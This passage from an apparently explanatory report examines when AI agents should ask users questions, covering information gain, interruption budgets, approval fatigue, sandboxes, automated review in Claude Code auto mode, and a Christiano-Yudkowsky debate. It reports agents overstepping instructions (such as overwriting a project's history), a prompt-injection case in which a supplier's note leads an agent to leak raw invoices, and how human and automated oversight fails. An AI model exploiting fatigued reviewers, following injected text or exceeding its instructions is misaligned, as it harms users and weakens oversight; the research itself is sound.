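A related family of methods, which robotics researchers developed before language-model agents existed, measures how much an answer would reduce the system's uncertainty, regardless of whether it would change the system's action. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, studies a robot that shows the user two or more ways of moving and asks which she prefers. A popular earlier approach, called volume removal, chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. The paper proves that, by this measure, showing the user two identical movements is an optimal question. Even when the movements differ, the question can be nearly useless. To halve the range of possible speeds, a robot might ask whether the user would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but she couldn't tell the difference.

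They proposed maximising the information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her reward function

The first term is large when the robot can't predict the user's answer, and the second is large when she would be choosing almost at random. The best questions are therefore easy for the user to answer but have answers that are hard for the robot to predict.

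In the same work, the robot subtracts a penalty for each question from that question's information gain and stops asking when the result is negative for even the best question. The penalty can depend on, for example, the time needed to answer or the number of similar questions the user has already seen. In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues noted that a choice between two options gives the robot at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. They proved that a robot learns most efficiently if it uses any demonstrations the user has given before it starts asking questions.

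The weakness of this approach is that information and the user's time are in different units. In the folder example, a perfect answer gives the agent 0.72 bits, whether the wrong layout would waste 20 minutes of the manager's time or two days. An answer with a 20 per cent error rate still gives it 0.18 bits, even though it wouldn't improve the decision. A designer who wants to subtract the minutes a question takes from the bits it provides has to decide how many minutes a bit is worth, and no single rate will suit both trivial and serious choices.

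More recent work uses information gain to train language models to ask better questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to how much the reply to its question raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal, with a reward of zero for saying nothing. The trained model improved the success rate of agents doing customer-service tasks by 3.7 per cent and added 0.3 steps per task. Although the reward doesn't account for the user's time, in one comparison the trained model stepped in 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training, presumably because it had learned to skip questions that brought no useful reply.

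Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, added a separate reward for when to ask. Their model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. On a set of questions about financial tables, the larger of two trained models asked about 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones. A version that relied on prompting alone asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones (41 per cent against 33). But only about 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the trained model's questions were still needless.

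### Budgets and the cost of attention

A simpler approach is to limit how many questions the agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such limits, which they call interruption budgets, along with a way to measure how much of the user's attention the questions take up:

attention cost = Σ (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

Each question in a conversation adds 1 to the sum, plus up to 1 if it is hard to read and up to 1 if the agent could have done without it. A language model gives the question a readability score r from 0 to 20 and a value score v from 0 to 10. The reading effort is 1 − r/20, and the avoidability is 1 − v/10. The value is high only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can get it from the user. Asking the manager whether she wants the folder arranged by client or by year might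 score 18 for readability and 9 for value, for a total of 1.2. A rambling question about who created a file, when the file's own record gives the name, might score 10 and 2, for a total of 2.3.

To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations and said which would be more tiring for the user. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators agreed with the formula 75 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Nearly all of this agreement came from the judge's scores for value. Question length predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance, so pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones.

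Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per task and earned 49.4 per cent of the available reward. The table shows the results for budgets of one to three questions.

| Budget | Fall in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
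| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Budgets look better in the third column than in the fourth because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. With a budget of one question, agents lost about half of the improvement that came from asking.

How many questions a model should be allowed to ask depends on how well it asks them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six models. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers subtracted three points of reward for each unit of attention used, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

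Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information rule that allowed a question only if its estimated information gain exceeded a set threshold. In customer service, it didn't reduce the attention cost at all, and it slightly lowered both the reward and the judged value of the questions. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the test used information gain instead of the expected improvement in the agent's decision. But it suggests that even a sound rule is of little use if its estimates are bad. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16 per cent.

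It worked better to have the agent check each question against a record of everything the user had already said, and then approve, reword or drop it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 per cent with little loss of reward. The same check without the record made results worse. In the shopping tasks, agents using the check sometimes mistook the options listed on a product page for the shopper's own preferences, and so dropped questions they should have asked.

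All the users in these tests were simulated by a language model, so they didn't get annoyed or give up halfway. The researchers' instructions determined how much these users volunteered, which made a large difference to the results. With GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one question, checking against the record raised the reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of simulated user is more realistic. The two annotators read conversations attributed to other people and didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

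### Who sets the price

Every version of the rule needs a value for the user's attention, and none of them supplies one. Dong and colleagues' method has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to specify how much a question burdens the user. They treat every question as equally burdensome and admit that this is a simplification. In practice, fatigue makes each further query more burdensome. Zhang and colleagues leave the value open and report that users are better off with a budget only if they would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

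An agent could try to infer how much a question would burden the user from what it knows about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something like this in tests by Pu and colleagues, asking a "busy executive" fewer than half as many questions. But a busy person may also have more to lose from a mistake, so the agent can't tell from her job title alone whether a question is worth her time.

Even if an agent weighs the user's time correctly, its decisions about when to ask can be unfair to some users. In the folder example, the question is worth 30 minutes for the one manager in five who wants the folder arranged by year and nothing for the other four, so it is worth 6 minutes on average. If answering took 7 minutes, the agent would never ask, and the same fifth of managers would get the wrong layout every time.

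Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, analysed this problem with a model in which users belong to two groups with mostly opposite tastes. If one group is small enough, asking nothing and serving the majority can be the best policy on average. They also tested the model's approach on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, with ten kinds of sushi and one possible question about each. Maximising the average benefit meant asking four questions. Giving more weight to the users who fared worst raised this to nine, and still more weight raised it to ten. In the theoretical model, however, a strong enough concern for the worst-off user brings the best number of questions back down to zero.

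The person who answers a question may not be the person who would suffer from a mistake. The manager spends her time on a question about the interview recordings, but her colleague would lose them. If the agent considers only how a question or a mistake would affect the manager, it will ask too few questions about other people's files.

### Pricing rare catastrophes

The calculation becomes unreliable when a mistake is very unlikely but very harmful. Suppose a file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the only copy of something that would take 1,000 hours to replace. A perfect answer about that file is worth 60,000 minutes divided by 10,000, or 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 1 in a million, the answer is worth less than four seconds, and the agent should go ahead without asking. Experience with a few thousand files would not be enough for any agent to tell which of these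 two chances is right.

Setting the loss extremely high doesn't solve the problem. If losing a file counts as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it justifies a question, so the agent will ask about all 3,000 files.

The usual solution is to exempt some decisions from the trade-off. The CAPTURE system weighs how useful a response would be to the user against how risky it is, but it considers only responses whose risk score is below a fixed limit, and nothing it remembers about the user's preferences can change that limit. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, confirmations that company policy required did not count towards the attention budget, so an agent could not save any of it by skipping them. Codex must likewise ask before it calls any tool labelled destructive.

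A fixed rule of this kind doesn't depend on estimating a tiny probability, but someone has to decide which actions the rule covers, and the system has to recognise them. An agent that must always ask before deleting the last copy of a file would ask about the interview recordings but not about "temp", which has an identical copy elsewhere.

### Questions that are only worth asking together

Looking at one question at a time can make a useful series of questions seem worthless. Suppose an agent can safely delete a set of drafts only if the client has signed off on the final version and nobody else is using the drafts. The agent thinks each condition has an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. Deleting the drafts is worth 10 minutes if both conditions hold and −30 otherwise, while archiving them is worth 0.

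Given what it knows now, the agent should archive the drafts. If it asks about the client and the manager says yes, there is still only a 50 per cent chance that deletion is safe. Deleting would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 minutes, so the agent should still archive the drafts. It would also archive them if the manager said no, so the question is worth nothing on its own. The same is true of the question about other users. But if the agent asks both, there is a 25 per cent chance it will learn that it can safely delete the drafts, so the pair is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes. If each answer takes the manager half a minute, the agent should ask both questions, but an agent that looks only one question ahead, as Dong and colleagues' does, will ask neither.

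Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in the sushi data. On average, asking one or two questions gave no more benefit than asking none. The benefit rose only with the third question and peaked at the fourth. An agent that stopped whenever the next question was not worth asking on its own would therefore have asked none.

Methods based on information gain are less prone to this mistake, because they would count each question about the drafts as a full bit of information. Bıyık and colleagues also showed that choosing the most informative question each time comes close to the best possible series, because later answers tend to overlap with what the robot has already learned. That guarantee covers how much the robot learns but not the value of the resulting decisions, which can jump when the robot learns the last missing fact.

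One remedy is to plan several questions ahead, but the number of cases grows quickly. With five possible questions and two answers to each, an agent must consider 10 cases to look one question ahead, 100 to look two ahead and 1,000 to look three ahead. Each case may need a fresh estimate from a language model. The agent can also put both questions about the drafts into one message and value them as a single query. This saves the manager an interruption, but asking for several things at once makes a message harder to read, and Zhang and colleagues' judge marks it down for that.

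## What frequent requests do to the user's attention

The calculations so far have counted only the minutes a question takes, but people who face many requests also stop reading them closely. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. It makes burden a safety problem, because past some volume each extra request makes the user less likely to catch a mistake in any of them.

### More flags than a person can check

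Even a tireless user has limited time. Suppose a system flags 10,000 items, only one of which is actually bad, and the user can check 1,000. If the list is in no useful order, she has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the bad item. At half a minute per item, those checks will take her more than eight hours.

In Yudkowsky's own example the ranking is much better, and the bad item is among the top 1,000 nine times out of ten. That may be tolerable for one task, but over ten such tasks there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one bad item never reaches the user. Both calculations also assume that she recognises every bad item she looks at.

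### How scrutiny falls as requests pile up

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence against that assumption. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

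These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company published them to support a product decision. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. Those whose sessions ran past 50 requests may also have differed from the rest. Still, a careful reviewer should have refused all of these commands.

Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions, up from the 93 per cent it reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But most of those actions are probably safe, so an attentive user would approve most of them too.

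If the testers' rates held for the manager in the folder example, and the requests arrived in random order, asking her about more files could protect fewer of the files whose loss would do real harm. There were 30 of these among the 3,000 files, and a lower cut-off put more of them on the agent's list. But the manager would refuse to delete such a file 17 per cent of the time during the first 50 requests, and 5 per cent of the time after that.

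| Files flagged | Harmful files among them | Average chance that she refuses | Harmful files saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 18 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 600 | 28 | 6% | 1.7 |
| 2,400 | 30 | 5.25% | 1.6 |

The agent gets better at finding harmful files, yet the manager saves fewer of them. Putting the riskiest files first would help, because she would deal with the worst cases before the extra requests arrived. Those requests could still do damage later if she kept clicking yes out of habit in her next session.

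Fatigue also makes the manager's answers less useful as evidence. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a command is dangerous. If she approves 97 per cent of safe commands and, like the testers, 86 per cent of dangerous ones, her approval should lower that chance only to 9 per cent.

### When users stop reviewing

Some users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. User review contributed to 105 of the reports, and in 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval of every request, known in slang as "YOLO mode". According to the paper, these users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the problem was an unclear request.

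Only 158 of the 290 reports describe incidents with confirmed harm. The others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no known damage yet. The reports also can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. The 80 cases make up 28 per cent of the total. By Anthropic's count, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. The two figures cover different tools and periods, but if about a quarter of all use goes unreviewed, we would expect about a quarter of mishaps to occur in unreviewed use even if review made no difference.

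Other users keep the requests but read them less carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

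The practitioners also said they paid more attention to some requests than to others. Of these practitioners, 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This would be a sensible way to handle many requests if people could do it reliably. But these are self-reports from people whom the researchers reached mainly through professional contacts and social media. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out, which suggests that people's intentions are a poor guide to what they do.

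### One question an hour from 30,000 agents

A programmer with one agent can try to read every request, but a company with thousands of agents would need a large staff to answer even occasional questions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

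If each agent asked one question an hour and each answer took a person one minute, the agents would generate 30,000 minutes (500 hours) of answering every hour. The question rate is an assumption for this calculation and doesn't come from Anthropic. Answering the questions would occupy 500 people for as long as the agents were running. If the agents ran day and night, covering a week would take about 2,100 people working 40 hours each.

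One question an hour is not a high rate. Mint also reports that Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour.

People at Anthropic see very little of this activity. A second monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Whether those 50 include the worst cases depends on how well the software ranks them, as it did with Yudkowsky's top 1,000.

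### Approving plans instead of steps

Interruption budgets limit the number of questions an agent can ask. An agent can also ask less often by covering more decisions in each request. Instead of asking the manager about 212 deletions one at a time, it could propose a plan to archive drafts older than two years and delete exact duplicates. She would then review a single proposal while it is still easy to change.

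Users seem to engage more with plans than with requests to take individual actions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. However, a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so these rates do not measure how well people spot danger.

When the manager approves a plan in advance, she gives up the chance to react to what the agent finds along the way. She might approve a plan to delete exact duplicates without realising that it includes "temp", the spreadsheet that the monthly report depends on. If the agent discovers that dependency halfway through, her earlier approval won't help unless the agent recognises that it has a reason to ask again.

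### Standing rules

Users can also set rules in advance for whole categories of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

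One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered only the ten requests that a model passed on to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model filtered requests | Set their own rules |
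| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set rules received fewer requests than those who approved every action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. They also blocked less than the group with the model filter, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Setting rules did not reliably save time either.

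Most participants used the rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then often said yes when asked. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach. They did not know that when they set the rule, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

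These results are evidence against the idea that people read more carefully when a system asks them less often. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, since the lowest refusal rate among Anthropic's testers came after 50 or more. Approval also wasn't always due to inattention. All 31 people whose rules led the assistant to ask them let it call the airport to confirm a flight. They hadn't requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it.

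The participants also had nothing real at stake. Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set rules, but the result was similar among the 94 eligible participants from the initial randomised sample. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't show why people with rules approved more overreach when asked.

A rule that settles matters in advance leaves no room for judgement about individual cases. "Never delete" would save the interview recordings but leave every duplicate in the folder. "Always allow deleting duplicates" would clear the duplicates but also delete "temp". Software can offer to turn repeated approvals into a rule, but a user who has said yes 40 times may only be tired of the question. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

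### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of technical limits on which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so the agent needs to ask the user for approval only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 per cent. The figure comes from the company's own internal use, and Anthropic does not explain how it measured it.

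In return, the user gives up control over what happens inside the sandbox. If the sandbox covers the shared folder, it protects the rest of the manager's computer but not her colleague's recordings. A narrower sandbox protects more files but blocks more legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the task, sometimes because it stopped the agent from running tests or building a program. The agent then offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox. After enough such offers, users tend to turn the sandbox off.

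Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. The user can review the combined result at the end instead of interpreting each command before it runs. In 112 routine tasks, this reduced interactions with the user without lowering the success rate. The system still has to ask before the agent reads a secret, because a later review can't undo that. Checking a long list of changes can also tire the user.

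### Predicting the user's answers

A system could spare the user most of its questions by predicting her answers. Christiano's "pseudo-genie", a term from his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, would consult her only at rare, random moments. If it asked one time in a hundred, the 30,000 agents would need five people at any moment instead of 500.

Christiano thought the alternative could require even more human effort than such numbers suggest. People making long-term decisions would need help from other AI systems, and those systems would ask questions of their own, so the effort required could grow exponentially.

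His weaker claim was that only a wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe that the original genie would not have caused. His stronger claim was that, if the person behaved sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to do so. He also thought that a classifier trained to spot instructions with even a 1 per cent chance of drawing a vigorous objection would catch most of those that would actually draw one. He set aside the problem that the system might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the person, and might then predict very strange answers.

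Yudkowsky largely accepted the weaker claim, but he expected most genies worth building to be unable to make these predictions reliably at "the most critical junctures". To explain why, he described ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" again for the tenth, which contains white balls. The mistake seems absurd to the person, but the prediction was reasonable given the AI's evidence.

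The barrels stand for questions about values that earlier answers don't settle. For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's suggestion that a strictly superhuman AI would not need actual human involvement. Such a system might answer every well-defined question better than people do and still need them to say which outcomes they prefer.

Yudkowsky also worried that small errors could add up. Suppose the manager asks whether there is a backup about once in every hundred requests. The best guess for any single request is that she won't ask, so a system that always acts on the likeliest answer will never predict the question, even after thousands of deletions. He anticipated the reply that a good predictor would realise the question was overdue, but a system with only a partial grasp of human behaviour might not, and matters could get gradually worse over a million simulated rounds.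 Skipping the real questions also changes what the person knows. Someone who has answered 99 of them may respond differently to the hundredth from someone seeing the system's work for the first time.

By the end, their disagreement about the weaker claim was mainly about how well the AIs that people ought to build could predict human behaviour. Christiano saw the argument as one step in a longer research programme, because it meant that anyone who could build a safe genie would have a fairly clear way to remove most of the human involvement.

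### Automatic review in practice

Claude Code's auto mode puts a model in the user's place, though for a narrower job. According to Anthropic, a fast filter that leans towards blocking first checks any action that the fixed rules don't already allow, and the actions it flags get a slower review. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

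Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17 per cent through. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions and let through 6.6 per cent of the cases where an agent had overstepped. The slower review therefore spares users many needless interruptions but misses more dangerous actions. The second test is small, but it illustrates Yudkowsky's concern that a system can be right about nearly all routine actions and still fail often on the few that matter.

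In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user could have corrected that mistake by answering one question.

However, automatic review appears to do better than real users. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent, and that auto mode's performance did not decline in longer sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had not been randomly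 assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic reported all these results itself.

This success only partly supports Christiano's proposal, because a reviewer that perfectly predicted the testers' answers would have approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. The actual reviewer did better by judging each command against rules about harm and consent instead of predicting how a tired person would answer.

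The user gives up her own judgement on individual actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but that doesn't help when the reviewer mistakenly allows a dangerous action. Christiano's pseudo-genie would consult the user at random, so it would at least occasionally ask her about such an action.

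## Whether the user understands the question and answers reliably

Even a user who reads every request can give a bad answer. Suppose the agent asks the manager, "Archive inactive client material?" and she says yes. She may think archiving makes a backup copy, when the agent means to move the files out of the folder. She may understand the question but not know which clients are still active. She may know that too, but click yes without thinking because a meeting is about to start. Or she may form an opinion about old client material only because she was asked.

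The agent sees the same "yes" in all four cases, but they need different remedies. Clearer wording would correct the misunderstanding about archiving, but it wouldn't tell her which clients are active. Asking again tomorrow might catch a careless click, but it wouldn't help if she had no opinion in the first place.

### The standard response model

Systems that learn from comparisons usually assume that a user tends to pick the option she likes better, but makes more mistakes when the options are close. For a choice between A and B, the standard response model is

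P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two options under her reward function, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost never makes a mistake when it is very large. The probability that she picks the better option depends only on the difference in value multiplied by β. She picks it 55 per cent of the time when this product is 0.2 and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3.

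An answer to a close comparison gives the agent very little information. Suppose the agent starts with no idea which option the user prefers. An answer that is right 95 per cent of the time gives it about 0.7 bits of information. If the comparison is close and the answer is right only 55 per cent of the time, the agent gets about 0.007 bits, a hundred times less. If it treats that answer as 95 per cent reliable, it will be 95 per cent sure of the user's preference when it should be only 55 per cent sure.

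### Questions that are easy to answer

Bıyık and colleagues used this model in their method for choosing questions by information gain. They tested the method against volume removal, an older method that can produce questions comparing almost identical options. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 30 questions each, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them.

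In all three tasks, participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the easier questions. But the researchers had asked participants to rank the relevant features beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. A user who hasn't worked out her priorities might find even a well-chosen comparison hard.

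Another way to avoid forced guesses is to let the user say that two options are about equal. In the extended model, she picks an option reliably only if it beats the other by a noticeable margin. With the margin that Bıyık and colleagues used and a scaled difference of 0.2, she would say "about equal" 46 per cent of the time, and her chance of choosing the worse option would fall from 45 to 23 per cent. In their simulations, allowing the "about equal" response consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

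A question is easy in this sense only if the response model is accurate about what the user can distinguish. The manager might see that two folder layouts are very different and still not know which would suit her, because she has never worked with either.

### Telling the user what to look at

A user can see the difference between two options and still not know what her choice is meant to teach the system. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that explains what it is trying to learn. In their main example, a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot may wrongly conclude from her demonstrations that distance from the person doesn't matter.

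Their method works in these steps:

1. The robot sorts the features of the task into those the user demonstrated carefully, those she neglected and those that are irrelevant, such as the mug's distance from an apple.
2. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it inferred about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
3. It chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the options tend to differ in those.
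4. It tells the user which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them.

The response model also changes to give each feature its own β. When the robot asks the user to think only about the person, it sets β to zero for every other feature. It then interprets her choice as if the laptop had not affected it.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a cup past a laptop, varying which features were neglected. Compared with the standard method, correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved its score by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The 30.8 per cent figure in the paper's abstract is the largest improvement in any of the 20 configurations, measured after four questions.

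Explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. When the user had neglected only one feature, the robot that explained its questions improved quickly and then got worse. The simulated user answered as though only that feature mattered, so the robot learned that she cared about distance from the person but didn't learn how to balance it against distance from the laptop.

In a study, 12 people each tried the robot with and without the corrected beliefs, and with and without explanations, answering ten questions for each of two tasks every time. Both parts of the method, the corrected beliefs and the explanations, significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and they reduced the workload that participants reported.

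However, participants didn't clearly prefer the explanations or feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to know. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

The study also gave the robot two advantages it would not have in practice. The researchers told participants what the goals were, so nobody had to work out their own preferences. The robot also had the correct list of neglected features. Without that list, the agent might wrongly tell the manager to concentrate on the age of the files. She could then overlook that some belong to a colleague, and the explanation would have made her answer worse.

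### Showing what an approval would do

An approval request can be clear and still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

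The researchers, three of whom also wrote the CAPTURE paper, built a prompt that describes the combined effect of the agent's steps. It includes the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind that statement, but the prompt contains no advice on whether to refuse. The researchers tested it with 80 volunteers, who each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

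| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

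Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts, and the effect of arranging those facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that arranging them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Arranging them made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the new prompt.

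Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description did. That would be a large burden for a user who faces hundreds of requests and might bring back the fatigue that makes her stop reading. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had more reason to stay alert than most users do.

The prompt can show a consequence only if the software has detected it. In a separate test of 120 unsafe steps, the monitoring software identified 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked enough evidence for the other six. A user who trusts the summary may be less likely to catch the seven missed steps, because the prompt would give her no sign of trouble.

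### When no explanation would help

Some decisions are too complicated for the user to judge even when she has all the relevant facts. In Yudkowsky's Go example, the human can see the whole board and knows every rule, but the reason a move is bad may lie in hundreds of possible continuations that she can't evaluate. A professional trying to explain a move to an amateur faces the same problem.

The value of information supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that the system should not make the move in that case. If the user approves whatever the system recommends, she is equally likely to say yes whether the move is good or bad. Her answer doesn't change the probability that the move is good, so asking her has no value. It may also do harm by making it look as though a human has checked the decision.

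But not acting also has a downside. At the lowest cut-off in the earlier folder example, the agent flagged 2,400 files, of which 30 would do real harm if lost. Leaving them all alone would protect those 30 but also leave 2,370 that the agent could safely have tidied. Yudkowsky's rule works well when the flags are few and the possible harm is great, but an agent that flags most of its task would get very little done by following it.

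Asking can still make sense when the decision depends partly on how much risk the user will accept. Suppose an agent proposes reorganising a database in a way that nobody on a manager's team could check. It could tell the manager that the change would save a day's work, with a 2 per cent chance of losing a week's data, and ask whether she accepts that risk. She has to trust the 2 per cent estimate, though, and if the true figure is 20 per cent, her careful answer won't protect the data. The agent's record on similar forecasts could give her some reason to trust the estimate, if someone has checked those forecasts against what happened.

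### Sincere answers based on false beliefs

A user can also answer wrongly because she misunderstands the system. The agent might ask the manager whether to merge two client folders. She says yes, assuming the agent will keep both versions of any files with the same name, but it overwrites the older ones. She knew what she wanted and answered honestly, but the action she approved was not the one she had in mind.

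In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that value alignment research has neglected this kind of mistake. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea and expects it to use good leaves. The nearest leaves are old and of poor quality, so the quickest plan would disappoint her. She also tells the robot to fetch a ladder and climb up to the good tea, but this robot can't climb ladders.

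A robot that followed her instructions literally would fail, while one that ignored them would lose the clue about the leaves. The proposed method works out what would have happened if her beliefs about the robot had been true. In that case, she would have tea made from good leaves, and the robot would have used the ladder. The outcome she expected must include whatever she wants, so the robot looks for its own plan to achieve all of it. If it can't find one, it asks whether she cares about particular parts, such as the use of the ladder.

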